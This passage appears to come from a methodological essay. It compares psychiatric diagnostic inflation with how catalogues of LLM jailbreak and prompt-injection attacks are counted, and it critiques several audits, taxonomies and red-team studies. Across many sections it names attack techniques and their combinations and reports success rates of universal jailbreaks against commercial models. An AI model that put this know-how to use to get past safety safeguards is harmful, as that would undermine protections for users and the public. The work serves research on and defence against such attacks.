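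The number of diagnoses in a list may not show how broadly it defines disorder. Dividing "sexual deviation" into separate diagnoses did not by itself make anyone newly diagnosable. DSM-5 replaced several disorders involving physical complaints with the broader "somatic symptom disorder", which critics argue can apply to people who are reasonably worried about a serious disease. If they are right, the change shortened the list but extended it to more people.

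Horizontal expansion is a form of scope expansion in the accounting identity for catalogues, but vertical expansion may not appear there. For example, if the compilers of an attack catalogue widened their definition of prompt injection, that entry would cover more attacks but the number of entries would stay the same.

### Two tests of looser criteria

In *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness*, Boysen (2011) compared the criteria for 81 disorders across successive editions from DSM-III to DSM-IV-TR and judged whether each change would, in theory, let more or fewer people qualify for a diagnosis. For example, adding an optional symptom to a checklist made a disorder more inclusive, while requiring symptoms to last longer made it more exclusive. Over the whole period, 63% of the disorders became more inclusive and 16% became more exclusive.

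Boysen and Ebersole applied the same method to 83 disorders in DSM-5, scoring each change +1 or −1 and adding up the scores for each disorder. Thirty disorders became more inclusive, 21 became more exclusive and 32 had no net change. The trend was still towards inclusion, but weaker than before, mainly because the compilers had lengthened many of the required symptom durations.

Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, however, found no inflation on average. They gathered 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same group of people under two consecutive editions of the DSM. For each disorder, they divided the rate of diagnosis under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one. If 10% of a group qualify under DSM-IV and 15% under DSM-5, this risk ratio is 1.5, which indicates inflation. A ratio below 1 means that fewer people qualify under the later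 edition. The average of 476 such ratios was 1.0. Haslam's article in The Conversation gives averages of 1.11 for the change to DSM-III-R, 0.95 for DSM-IV and 1.01 for DSM-5, none of them reliably different from 1.

Diagnosis rates for some disorders did change substantially. Fabiano and Haslam, quoted by Aftab, report that the rate of attention-deficit disorder rose by 18% between DSM-III and DSM-III-R. It rose by 33% and 17% in the next two revisions, though neither increase was statistically significant. Compounded, the three increases would mean that about 84% more people are diagnosed under DSM-5 than under DSM-III. The rate of autism rose by 50% in the first revision, based on a single study, and fell by 15% in DSM-5.

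Some of the apparent inflation came from patients moving between categories. DSM-5 relaxed the criteria for anorexia and bulimia partly because too many patients were ending up in a catch-all category for eating disorders. Diagnoses of anorexia and bulimia rose, and those in the catch-all category fell.

The overall result went against Haslam's own 2016 article, which had concluded from examples such as post-traumatic stress disorder that criteria had tended to loosen. But in a manual with hundreds of disorders, anyone can find examples of both loosening and tightening.

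### Why the answers differ

Boysen and Ebersole counted changes to the diagnostic rules, while Fabiano and Haslam measured how such changes affected the number of people diagnosed. As Boysen and Ebersole acknowledge, their scoring gives the same weight to shortening a required duration by a month as to abolishing it. The effect of a change depends on how many people are close to the threshold. Their scheme gives one point each to two changes tested in a study of generalised anxiety disorder that they cite. Requiring both restlessness and muscle tension, instead of just one of them, cut the rate by 45%. Reducing the required duration from six months to three raised it by only 18%.

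Even careful readers of diagnostic criteria can misjudge whether a revision widens or narrows a diagnosis. Boysen and Ebersole thought it hard to see the DSM-5 revision of autism as anything but a widening, since it combined five disorders, dropped a language requirement and relaxed the age of onset. But when researchers applied the old and new criteria to the same people, fewer qualified under DSM-5.

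Diagnosing the same people, with the same symptoms, under both editions is therefore the stronger test of whether criteria have loosened, because changes in public awareness, drug marketing or the true amount of illness can't explain a difference in the rates.

The design has weaknesses, though. Most inpatients with schizophrenia are probably ill enough to qualify under any edition, so sampling them could miss the effect of looser criteria on mild cases. Boysen and Ebersole raise a similar worry about an early estimate for somatic symptom disorder, which came from hospital patients. An average across disorders is also a poor guide to the number of people affected, because a small rise in a common disorder can outweigh a large fall in a rare one.

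Fabiano and Haslam's finding that generalised anxiety disorder rose by 66% in DSM-5 is also odd, because Boysen and Ebersole found no net change in its criteria. Some of the pooled studies may have tested draft criteria that the association later abandoned. Boysen and Ebersole cite a 2010 study of such a draft.

The same-sample design also can't test the complaint about added disorders, because calculating a ratio requires criteria from both editions. Boysen and Ebersole's review had the same gap because it compared only disorders with a direct counterpart in DSM-IV-TR, which left out hoarding disorder and the new diagnosis for children's temper outbursts. Haslam accepts that horizontal expansion "has surely occurred", so Frances may be right that new diagnoses have widened the manual's scope even if he is wrong about a general loosening of criteria.

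In the psychiatric journal column *Kaleidoscope*, Tracy, Joyce and colleagues infer from the pooled result that changes in the prevalence of illnesses do not generally come from the diagnostic system. That is reasonable for a disorder whose criteria have stayed steady, but it doesn't follow for attention-deficit disorder or for the total number of people with any diagnosis, which a new disorder can raise.

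Researchers could use the same design on attack catalogues by having the same people label a fixed collection of attacks under an old and a new version of a catalogue. Comparing the two sets of labels would show which entries the compilers had split and which attacks the old version had left out.

### What justifies a separate diagnosis?

Psychiatrists have tried to set standards for when a condition deserves its own entry. In 1970 Robins and Guze proposed five kinds of evidence: a clear clinical description, laboratory findings, a boundary with other disorders, a distinctive course over time and a tendency to run in families. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* describes a later version by Kendler that includes response to treatment.

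These tests helped to make hoarding a separate disorder in DSM-5. Doctors had previously considered it a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Cooper lists as evidence for the split that hoarding feels different to the patient, seems to respond differently to various drugs and develops differently with age.

Few diagnoses pass all the tests. *Bodily distress syndrome* applies a similar list of tests to a proposed diagnosis for patients with persistent physical symptoms. It cites studies on the syndrome's symptoms, boundaries, course and treatment, but found none on its biology or on whether it runs in families. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* says the great shock of the past forty years is that the DSM-III and DSM-IV categories have not met Robins and Guze's standards.

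Kendell and Jablensky responded to this problem by separating validity from usefulness. *Clusters, lines and webs* summarises their view that a valid syndrome needs a "zone of rarity" around it and should be defined by something deeper than symptoms and course. Suppose researchers place a thousand patients on a scale from purely anxious to purely depressed. If most are near the two ends and few are in the middle, that is evidence for two conditions, but if most are in the middle, any dividing line is a convention.

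A diagnosis can be useful without such a gap if it tells a doctor something about a patient's likely future or the best treatment. Blood pressure, for example, runs continuously from low to high, so doctors have to choose a cut-off for high blood pressure, but the diagnosis is useful because treatment helps to prevent heart disease. *U.S. health professionals’ perspectives on orthorexia nervosa* makes a similar point about a proposed diagnosis for an unhealthy fixation on healthy eating. Whether it is distinct from other eating disorders may matter less than whether it helps a clinician understand the patient.

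Psychiatrists can also merge diagnoses when separating them isn't useful. The World Health Organization dropped the traditional subtypes of schizophrenia from ICD-11, its classification of diseases, because it found too little evidence that they predicted how a patient's illness would progress or respond to treatment.

The distinction matters for attack catalogues because their compilers write mainly for defenders. Response to treatment has a close parallel in a separable defence, which stops one of two attacks but not the other. Two attacks that differ only by degrees may still be worth listing separately, perhaps because different teams handle them. Listing them separately makes the catalogue more useful, but isn't good evidence that attackers have two distinct methods.

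### One patient, several diagnoses

Splitting can also increase the number of diagnoses each patient receives. *Psychiatric comorbidity: fact or artifact?* reports that up to 45% of psychiatric patients meet the criteria for more than one disorder within a year. This overlap, called comorbidity, may occur because one disorder often leads to another, or because the manual has divided one condition into several and the same patient qualifies for all of them.

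*Psychiatric comorbidity* (Nordgaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "comorbidity" to Feinstein, who introduced it to general medicine in 1970. He meant a distinct additional illness, such as pneumonia in a patient with lung cancer. Doctors can tell these two illnesses apart by their causes and their effects on the body. But most mental disorders have no known cause, and a symptom such as anxiety occurs in many of them. Michael First therefore separated true comorbidity from "artifactual" comorbidity, a by-product of splitting broad disorders into narrow ones, and argued that most psychiatric comorbidity is artifactual.

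*Comorbidity in psychiatry* lists four features of the diagnostic system that Maj identified as causes of comorbidity. The system has more categories than it used to, few rules by which one diagnosis excludes another, and strict checklists. The compilers of DSM-III also ruled that the same symptom could not appear under more than one disorder. If anxiety can't be a listed symptom of depression, a depressed patient who is also anxious needs a second diagnosis.

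Nordgaard and colleagues describe a man with schizophrenia who was also diagnosed with attention-deficit disorder at 28 because he was restless and could not concentrate. Both are well-known features of schizophrenia, so the second diagnosis may have described the first illness again. Such a mistake could be dangerous, since doctors often treat attention-deficit disorder with stimulants, which some studies have linked to worse psychosis in people with schizophrenia.

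The argument is a convincing account of how splitting can create comorbidity, but it doesn't establish how much of the overlap is artificial. First says most of it is, because few mental disorders meet Feinstein's definition, but a disorder with an unknown cause may still be a separate illness. Nordgaard and colleagues note that the word "comorbid" appeared nowhere in DSM-III and more than 600 times in DSM-5. This is weak evidence of splitting, because psychiatrists only began to use the word in the 1980s. Still, a patient with three diagnoses doesn't necessarily have three illnesses, just as one attack can be given three labels.

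### Where the comparisons fail

Species share a common descent, so a taxonomist who splits one can be wrong about whether two populations have in fact separated. Attacks have no comparable descent, because an attacker can combine the wording of one technique with the delivery of another, and two people can invent the same technique independently. Some attacks do derive from earlier ones, but knowing that one was copied from another doesn't settle whether it should have its own entry. De Queiroz's idea of a separately evolving lineage is therefore little help in classifying attacks.

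Attackers adapt to defences on purpose, whereas psychiatry has no opponent who wants its classification to fail. Psychiatric conditions do change in response to diagnosis, through what the philosopher Ian Hacking called "looping effects". As Haslam explains, people come to see themselves through a label and change their behaviour, which in turn changes the condition that psychiatrists study. When a defence blocks one form of an attack, attackers look for a form that it misses, and they can build attacks that fall between two listed techniques. A zone of rarity between two attacks may therefore disappear as soon as someone has a reason to fill it. A defence that stops only one of two attacks today may stop both or neither after the next round of changes.

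Attacks are easier to experiment on than species or patients, because a tester can run a stored attack thousands of times, change one part of it and try it against several defences. Someone compiling a list can therefore test whether two attacks are distinct, though the result will hold only for the models and defences tested.

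## One attack under many names

Synonyms are one term in the accounting identity, and the audit that produced the figure of 2,521 is probably the largest attempt to find them. In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues reported that they had used an LLM to collect attack names from 932 papers and had then merged the names that seemed to mean the same thing. They counted distinct attacks only as a step toward finding gaps in benchmarks, and they checked this step less carefully than the later ones.

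### From 932 papers to 24 cells

The papers date from 2023 to April 2026. The audit covers only inference-time attacks, which people carry out while a model is in use, and leaves out tampering with a model's training.

| Stage | Number | What one item is |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected | 932 | a paper |
| Papers with a relevant attack | 863 | a paper |
| Mentions | 6,366 | an attack as one paper describes it |
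| Groups | 2,521 | a set of mentions treated as the same attack |
| Groups with a place in the taxonomy | 2,360 | the same |
| Leaves in use | 401 | a lowest-level category with at least one group |
| Grid cells in use | 19 of 24 | a pairing of a target with a type of defence |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and recorded the name of every specific attack, a description, an example, and whether the paper presented the attack as its own. It was instructed to skip broad terms and mere components, so an encoding such as Base64 counted only if a paper presented it as an attack. The same encoding could therefore count in one paper and not in another.

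To group mentions, the researchers standardised capital letters, hyphens and abbreviations, then applied more than 50 hand-made clusters of alternative names. They also blocked some merges so that GCG, the program that finds adversarial suffixes, would not be counted under a broad label like "gradient-based". Merging two variants removes any real difference between them from the count.

The researchers then assigned each group to a single leaf, about 5% by matching names and the rest by having Gemini read the name and up to 800 characters of description. They reviewed the 161 groups that fitted no leaf and dropped them as out of scope or not attacks. The headline total of 2,521 still includes these groups, so 2,360 would have been a better figure.

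The rule of one leaf per group also hides combinations. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators labelled the techniques in a set of jailbreak conversations, and most conversations needed more than one label. Role play appeared 331 times as part of a combined attack. A scheme with one label per attack must record each of these as either role play or the technique that accompanied it.

The last step places the leaves in a grid of four targets by six types of defence that an attack gets past. GCG's leaf shares a cell with 124 others, all of which disguise text to get harmful output. Two attacks in the same cell can have little else in common.

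### Twenty-nine names for GCG

GCG, a program that writes jailbreaks, appears in 376 of the papers under 29 names. AutoDAN, another such program, appears in 259 under 11 names. Listing every name separately would produce 40 entries for these two attacks.

An attack can therefore have many names, but these figures are weak evidence of how much synonyms would inflate a whole catalogue. The 38 surplus names would lengthen a list of 2,521 by only 1.5%, and the paper doesn't give name counts for any other attack. GCG and AutoDAN also had more chances than most attacks to acquire names, because both date from 2023 and researchers cite them often. The average group has about two and a half mentions, and an attack that only one paper mentions will rarely have a second name.

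The paper also reports that normalisation cut the 6,366 mentions by 60.4%. Much of that cut comes from the same attack appearing in many papers, so the percentage is not a rate of duplicate naming. GCG appears in 376 papers, which supply at least 376 mentions, so merging them into one group removes at least 375. Only 28 of those removals eliminate surplus names. For AutoDAN, merging removes at least 258 mentions, 10 of them for surplus names. Across both attacks, surplus names account for 38 of at least 633 removals, or 6% at most. The same calculation for the whole literature would require the number of different names before merging, which Iyer and colleagues don't report.

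Some of the 29 names may not be synonyms. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing automated attacks, lists GCG, GCG-Multi and GCG-Transfer separately. GCG finds a suffix for one request. GCG-Multi looks for a single suffix that works on many requests, and GCG-Transfer does so against several models at once. These are different settings of one program, so it is reasonable to merge them, but doing so combines variants rather than removing duplicate names.

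AutoDAN has the opposite problem, because two teams gave that name to different programs in October 2023. *AutoDAN* (2023), by Liu, Xu and colleagues, starts with human-written jailbreaks and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the more successful ones. The other *AutoDAN* (2023), by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, uses the model's gradients to generate readable text from scratch, one token at a time. *COLD-Attack* (2024) calls them "AutoDAN-Liu" and "AutoDAN-Zhu" to distinguish them. A later program, *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), uses a team of LLM agents to discover new strategies, and its developers call it "fundamentally different" from the Liu version.

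Matching by name would merge all of these. Iyer and colleagues, who attribute the name to Liu's team, say their own rules separate different techniques that share a name. But a manual check of suspicious cases found 16 in which the rules had failed to separate different methods.

The same check found five rediscoveries, where a paper presented an existing attack as new without crediting the original. These are more troubling than ordinary synonyms because they are harder to detect. Everyone who writes "GCG" or "Greedy Coordinate Gradient" knows they mean the same 2023 program, so a careful editor can merge the two names. When two teams independently invent the same attack and name it differently, no one can tell from the names that it is a duplicate. One of the main checks looked for groups that several papers claimed as their own, which catches a rediscovery only if the two names have already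 been merged, so five is probably a large undercount. The process also missed at least one ordinary synonym, "twinbreak", which was among the 161 dropped groups even though it was already in the taxonomy as an alias.

### Categories that hold too much

The taxonomy also lumps different attacks together. Sixty leaves each hold ten or more groups, and the largest, for adversarial changes to images, holds 126. That leaf includes both pictures of written text and images altered using a model's gradients. The first kind works because the model can read, and the second because tiny pixel changes can mislead it, so it would be odd to call them one attack.

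The paper gives sizes for six of these crowded leaves, which hold 361 groups in total. If the other 54 hold at least ten each, the sixty contain at least 901 groups, or 38% of all groups placed in the taxonomy. The 401 leaves in use are therefore no more reliable as a count of distinct attacks than the 2,521 groups. The groups may include unmerged synonyms and trivial variants, but some leaves certainly combine attacks that work differently.

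Iyer and colleagues recommend dividing each of the six leaves into four. These splits would be useful, but they would add 18 leaves without anyone discovering a new attack. Splitting can also easily create duplicates. In this proposal, "genetic" methods appear among the subdivisions of two leaves, one for attacks that an LLM refines repeatedly and one for attacks that evolve.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, sorts jailbreaks by mechanism into 17 leaves, whereas Iyer and colleagues have 316 leaves for jailbreaking. Scope explains some of the gap, since MLCommons covers only attacks that take a single prompt. But even without the 48 leaves for images, sound and video, the 36 for agents and all 79 for deception and psychological manipulation, which include the multi-turn attacks, Iyer and colleagues still have 153, nine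 times as many as MLCommons. Much of the remaining difference must come from how finely each team divided the attacks.

The 106 empty leaves are placeholders for attacks such as instructions hidden in audio or planted in a calendar invitation. The paper says in one place that some came from threat modelling alone, that is, from reasoning about what an attacker could do. Elsewhere it calls them all "documented attack types", so it is unclear how many anyone has carried out.

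Placeholders make sense for a team looking for gaps in benchmarks, because a list drawn only from published attacks can't show what researchers have overlooked. But they are a poor basis for a count. A fifth of the 507 leaves record no attack from the corpus, yet the paper uses all 507 to describe how research is distributed. Its finding that 74% of leaves concern getting past a model's safety training therefore partly reflects which possibilities the researchers thought of. The number of leaves also wouldn't change if someone demonstrated one of the placeholder attacks for the first time.

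### Is the novelty rate 18% or 45%?

The paper says that the novelty rate has settled at around 18%, and that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. It also counts 1,133 of the 2,521 groups, or 45%, as novel. Both rates come from the same data. The half-yearly figures contain 1,173 claims of novelty among 6,366 mentions, or 18.4%, so the 18% is a share of mentions, while the 45% is a share of groups.

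Suppose ten papers each introduce one attack and compare it with the same four older ones. Of the 50 mentions, 10 are of new attacks, or 20%. Grouping mentions of the same attack leaves 14 different attacks, of which 10 are new, or 71%. If each paper had compared its attack with nine older ones instead, the new attacks' share of mentions would have fallen to 10%, even though the number of new attacks was the same.

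The rate by mentions is the probability that a randomly chosen mention comes from a paper that presents the attack as its own. The rate by groups is the share of named attacks in the corpus that a paper in the corpus introduced. Somebody else introduced the remaining 55%, perhaps in a paper missing from the corpus or on an internet forum.

The choice changes how the categories rank. The shares of groups in the table are approximate because a few groups contain more than one claim.

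| Category | Claims of novelty | Share of mentions | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 628 | 21.9% | 47% |
| Prompt injection | 148 | 31.4% | 55% |
| Information disclosure | 40 | 39.6% | 48% |
| Decoding manipulation | 34 | 41.5% | 55% |
| Service disruption | 46 | 34.3% | 45% |
| Methods of generating attacks | 270 | 11.0% | 55% |

Iyer and colleagues infer from the 11% that work on generating attacks has moved from discovery to refinement. But that rate counts mentions, and it is low because the category includes GCG and AutoDAN, which hundreds of papers use for comparison. Measured by groups, the category is as novel as any other.

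The trend over time has the same weakness. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the novelty rate rose from 17.9% to 20.4%, but the number of novelty claims per paper fell slightly, from 1.42 to 1.38. The rate rose because papers mentioned fewer attacks, an average of 6.8, down from 7.9.

Neither rate measures how many attacks work in a new way. Gemini marked an attack as novel if the paper presented it as its own contribution. The researchers corrected 33 false claims and call the count of 1,133 novel groups an upper bound. Most of these groups don't extend the taxonomy either. Only 401 leaves are in use, so most of the 1,133 must share a leaf with other attacks. GCG's leaf holds 67 groups, and 27 of them count as novel.

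### How far to trust the sorting

Two experts checked 200 of Gemini's placements, and the paper reports that 92% were correct. That figure depends on what counts as correct, since one expert accepted 92% and the other only 72%. On 115 cases that both labelled separately, they chose the same leaf 70.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost the same at 0.70, because two people choosing among 507 leaves would seldom agree by luck.

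In 29 of their 34 disagreements, one expert accepted Gemini's leaf and the other wanted a more specific leaf on the same branch. Like ornithologists, they disagreed about how finely to split categories, even though both read the same descriptions under the same written rules. When the researchers had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the 200 attacks again, it agreed with Gemini on 63% of the leaves, 80.5% of the grid cells and 94.5% of the targets. Findings about broad targets are therefore fairly reliable, but more than a third of attacks might change leaf if someone used a different model.

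How well Gemini collected the names is harder to judge. One expert read 13 papers and found that Gemini had recorded 76 of the 85 attacks the papers described in substance (89.4% recall). For eight of the papers, the expert saw Gemini's answers first, which may have made omissions harder to notice. All nine missed attacks were obscure, so the audit probably undercounts little-known methods rather than famous ones. The expert found no false extractions, but the 161 dropped groups show that there were some.

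Every paper in the corpus came from the *LLM Security Database*, a public collection run by Promptfoo, which sells AI security testing. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company. Promptfoo says that a person approves each new paper and warns that recent ones may be missing, but Iyer and colleagues found no formal criteria for inclusion. They checked the corpus against the references of an independent survey on AI agents. The survey cited 26 attack papers within the database's scope, and the corpus included only 8 of them. The sample is small and covers one subfield, but a corpus missing so many relevant papers can't provide a full count of attack names.

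The researchers reply that papers in the corpus describe the techniques from all 18 missing papers, so the taxonomy covers them. That is reassuring about broad coverage, though nearly anything fits in a taxonomy with sixty catch-all leaves. The missing papers still lower the 45% novelty figure, because an attack counts as old when the paper that introduced it is absent.

The corpus is also mostly recent, with 305 papers from the first months of 2026 and three from the first half of 2023. Other researchers have had little time to rename an attack from March 2026, or to notice that it repeats an earlier one, so the newest groups will tend to look more distinct than they may turn out to be.

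### Comparing attacks instead of names

None of these reliability checks tests the merging of names, which is the step that matters most for synonyms. The experts and the second model checked whether a group belonged in its leaf, but nobody sampled merged names to see whether they referred to one attack, or separate groups to see whether any were duplicates. Iyer and colleagues describe 2,521 as a lower bound on the number of "distinct attack identifiers", but these are names, and the number of distinct attacks could be lower.

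Better name-matching also couldn't settle whether two attacks work differently, because the whole pipeline relies on papers' descriptions of their own methods. The grid comes closest to testing mechanism, since its columns depend on which defence would stop an attack. But these are ideal defences, such as a model that "perfectly decodes all representations", and the researchers assigned attacks to them by judgement, without running any experiments.

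*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) offers a more direct method. It notes that researchers often publish attacks as small variations on a prompt or program, and that results depend on details such as how an automated judge decides that a model has complied. It rebuilds published attacks as working code, with shared components for running the model and judging its answers, so that only the code specific to each attack differs. If two differently named attacks had nearly the same attack-specific code, that would be good evidence that the names are synonyms. Similar success rates would be much weaker evidence, because two unrelated methods can both succeed 60% of the time while working on different requests and failing against different defences.

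## New attacks and new combinations of old ones

Merging duplicate names does not remove attacks that combine known tactics from a list. For example, someone can fake authority and encode a request in the same message, then publish the result under a new name. The new name is not a synonym, because nobody has published that combination before, but both tactics may already be listed separately.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tactics. With 20 tactics there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples, so a catalogue that listed every tactic, pair and triple would have 1,350 entries. Discovering one more tactic would add 211 entries to that catalogue.

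Some researchers claim that most new attacks are combinations of old ones. If they are right, a long catalogue could contain relatively few ideas.

### Primitives, composites and variants

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of commercial models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They call a single component tactic a primitive. A composite specifies two or more primitives and their arrangement. The testers run variants, which are composites with the details fixed, such as whether a data format is JSON or XML.

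They collected 67 primitives. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone. Another 21 are augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. The rest are 17 transformations, such as encodings, and 6 follow-ups, fixed messages the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

Each variant has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, and at most one transformation and one follow-up. That allows 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7, or about six billion, combinations (the 18 and the 7 each include the option of none). The researchers count more than 100 million even after excluding invalid combinations, so a compiler who adds each one that somebody writes up will never run out of entries.

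The team tested 1,000 random variants and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. They called a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random variants and 385 of the expert's met that threshold. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random variants and 231 of the expert's did. No variant met it against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

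The 385 universal jailbreaks are not evidence of 385 different weaknesses, because Timm and colleagues found that the expert relied on a small set of effective primitives. They also inferred that the expert had exploited the same weak points as random search, because the two pools' success rates were closely correlated across ten pairings of model and subject (rank correlation 0.93). But the correlation shows only that both pools did best on the same pairings, which could also happen with quite different attacks if a model's safeguards on a subject were poor. Both pools also drew on the same 67 primitives, so neither could reveal a weakness that required a different one.

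Their figures for individual primitives are more informative. For each primitive, they compared the success rate of random variants that included it with the rate of those that didn't. Several primitives the expert had left out made almost no difference to the success rate or lowered it. Adding one of these to a working attack creates a new composite, and perhaps a new name, without improving the attack.

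### Discounting overlapping combinations

To estimate what it costs to find a jailbreak, Timm and colleagues had to discount successes that were nearly the same. They used the formula

N = (Σᵥ wᵥ)² / Σᵤᵥ wᵤ Rᵤᵥ wᵥ.

Here wᵥ is the weight of variant v, which is larger for variants more likely to pass the tests. Rᵤᵥ is the overlap between variants u and v, calculated as the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either. Primitives that occur in every variant in the pool don't count.

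Dividing each weight by the total turns this into the ecologists' similarity-sensitive diversity at order 2, with overlap as the measure of similarity. Suppose ten equally successful variants in a large pool each have four primitives, three shared by all ten and one unique. Any two variants share three of their five distinct primitives, an overlap of 0.6. The average similarity of two random draws is (10 + 90 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.64, so the ten jailbreaks count as N = 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6.

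This is a sensible way to stop combinations from inflating a count, but it treats all primitives as equally important. Two attacks that differ only in persona get the same overlap as two that differ only in core strategy. Splitting also remains a problem, now with primitives instead of attacks, because dividing one primitive into two could make some variants share less and so raise N.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes another unit, the "technique shape". Two injections have the same shape if they break out of their context in the same way, gain the same type of privilege, have the same list of intents and return their results through the same channel. Wording doesn't matter, so paraphrases don't add to the count, but combinations of components still do, as with composites. Five options for each of the four components would give 5⁴ = 625 shapes from 20 options. The paper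 recommends untried combinations as ideas for testers, which is reasonable, though a list of possible shapes would include many that nobody has used and some that wouldn't work.

Evidence on whether combining tactics makes an attack stronger is mixed. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* cites a study in which using several separators, pieces of text that cut an injected instruction off from what precedes it, worked better than using one. But in *Guarding the Guardrails*, the most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), and two techniques did about as well alone. Lexical tricks succeeded in 12 of 41 conversations (29%), and leading the model on gradually succeeded in 12 of 36 (33%). The comparison isn't controlled, since people may save combinations for harder tasks, and 20 conversations is a small sample. Still, these results give no reason to assume that a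 pair works better than a single technique.

### Rebuilding later attacks from earlier ones

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh et al., 2025) tested the recombination claim by trying to describe later jailbreaks in terms of earlier ones. The study used 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline compared harmful requests with their jailbreak versions and extracted "skills", which are short descriptions of the tactics used. One tactic, shared by the persuasion-based method PAP and the strategy-finding program AutoDAN-Turbo, is to present a request as academic work. The researchers compressed the 16,901 extracted skills into a dictionary of about 397 primitives.

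They did this with sparse dictionary learning. In general, the method begins by turning each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar vectors. A program then looks for a limited set of reference vectors (the dictionary) from which it can approximately rebuild every skill, using only a few reference vectors each time. The usual version minimises

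Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖₁,

where xᵢ is the vector for skill i, the columns of D are the primitives, and aᵢ holds the weight of each primitive in that skill. The first term is the error in the rebuilt skills. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and a larger λ makes the penalty harsher. The program starts with a rough dictionary, finds the best few weights for each skill, adjusts the dictionary to reduce the errors, and repeats.

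The finished dictionary includes the primitives "executable code request" and "authority narrative priming". The skill of demanding a program while posing as a senior official might be represented as 0.7 of the first plus 0.4 of the second, with zero for the other 395.

For the test, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to rebuild skills from attacks published afterwards. On average, each unseen skill needed only about five to seven primitives. The researchers also scored how well the dictionary explained the unseen skills. The score rose as they added more of the earlier attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, on a scale their project page doesn't state. They take this as evidence that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

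In sparse dictionary learning, the size of the dictionary depends on the settings. A different penalty could have given 200 primitives or 800, so 397 should not be read as the number of tactics that exist. The researchers report a compression of about 35-fold, although 16,901 divided by 397 is nearly 43. The difference is probably because only the skills from before the cutoff went into the dictionary.

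### Is a good reconstruction evidence of a shared mechanism?

A good reconstruction shows that the old vocabulary can describe the new skill, but it doesn't show that the new skill and the old ones work on a model for the same reason. Two tactics can have similar descriptions, such as "hides a harmful aim behind an innocent purpose", and exploit different weaknesses. Using one automated pipeline for all the papers may make the tactics look more alike, because it will tend to describe different things in the same stock phrases.

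A dictionary of this size is also very flexible, since there are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397, even before setting the weights. A useful control would be to rebuild skills unrelated to jailbreaks, such as the techniques of honest teachers or advertisers. If the dictionary explained those nearly as well, a high score for a new jailbreak would mean little.

The need for five to seven primitives per skill is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim. A skill is supposed to be a single tactic rather than a whole attack, so if later attackers had only reused old tactics, one primitive should often be nearly enough. A mixture of six could be an old idea that the dictionary represents poorly or a new idea that merely resembles six old ones.

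The test also covers only about three months of later attacks, all from 2024, so it can't show that the attacks on AI agents published since then add nothing new.

The defence results are better evidence because they concern how models behave. Dabas and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, on attacks that combined skills from the dictionary. The models gave fewer harmful answers to unseen attacks. They didn't refuse many more harmless requests, which makes it less likely that they had only become more cautious in general. The resulting open model did better than o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, against most families of attack. If training on old attacks helps a model resist later ones, the two probably share something that affects how the model responds.

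They also found that simple defences failed against elaborate attacks, and that models needed practice with deeper combinations of skills to resist them. A defence that handles each part of an attack separately can therefore still fail against the whole, which may justify listing some composites as well as primitives.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* takes the reduction further. It models a contest between a defender and an attacker who hides a harmful aim by combining skills such as role play, metaphor and fiction, and it treats many existing methods as versions of this one strategy. An attack based on the theory outperformed existing methods, so the description has some practical value. But it is abstract enough to fit almost any jailbreak, so a catalogue based on it could have a single entry. The analysis also finds that attackers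 can make more combinations than defenders can realistically monitor, so combinations can burden defenders even when they contain no new idea.

### Six ways to build an injection

Damianakis and Psounis built their taxonomy, PIAtlas, by asking which parts of an injected text an attacker could change while still making the same request, rather than by compressing a list of attacks. They found six such parts and made each one a class.

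The study used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks. A template is an attack text with a placeholder for the request. The study also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack an email assistant with working defences. One template can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
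|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | the apparent source | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | how legible the text is to inspection | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | the situation or role | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | the form of the response | 8.4% | 11.8% |

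The median benchmark template has two classes and three techniques, and no template has more than five classes. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks usually combine a few mechanisms.

For the benchmarks, this overstates how often templates combine mechanisms. Every injection gives an instruction, so almost every template counts as instruction manipulation, even a plain command with no trick. Leaving that class out, about 38% of the benchmark templates use no other mechanism, roughly another 38% use one, and only about 24% combine two or more, compared with about 77% in the competition. People who had to get past real defences seem to have combined mechanisms much more often, which supports the recombination claim better than the median does. However, the competition figure describes what people tried, and only 1.4% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal.

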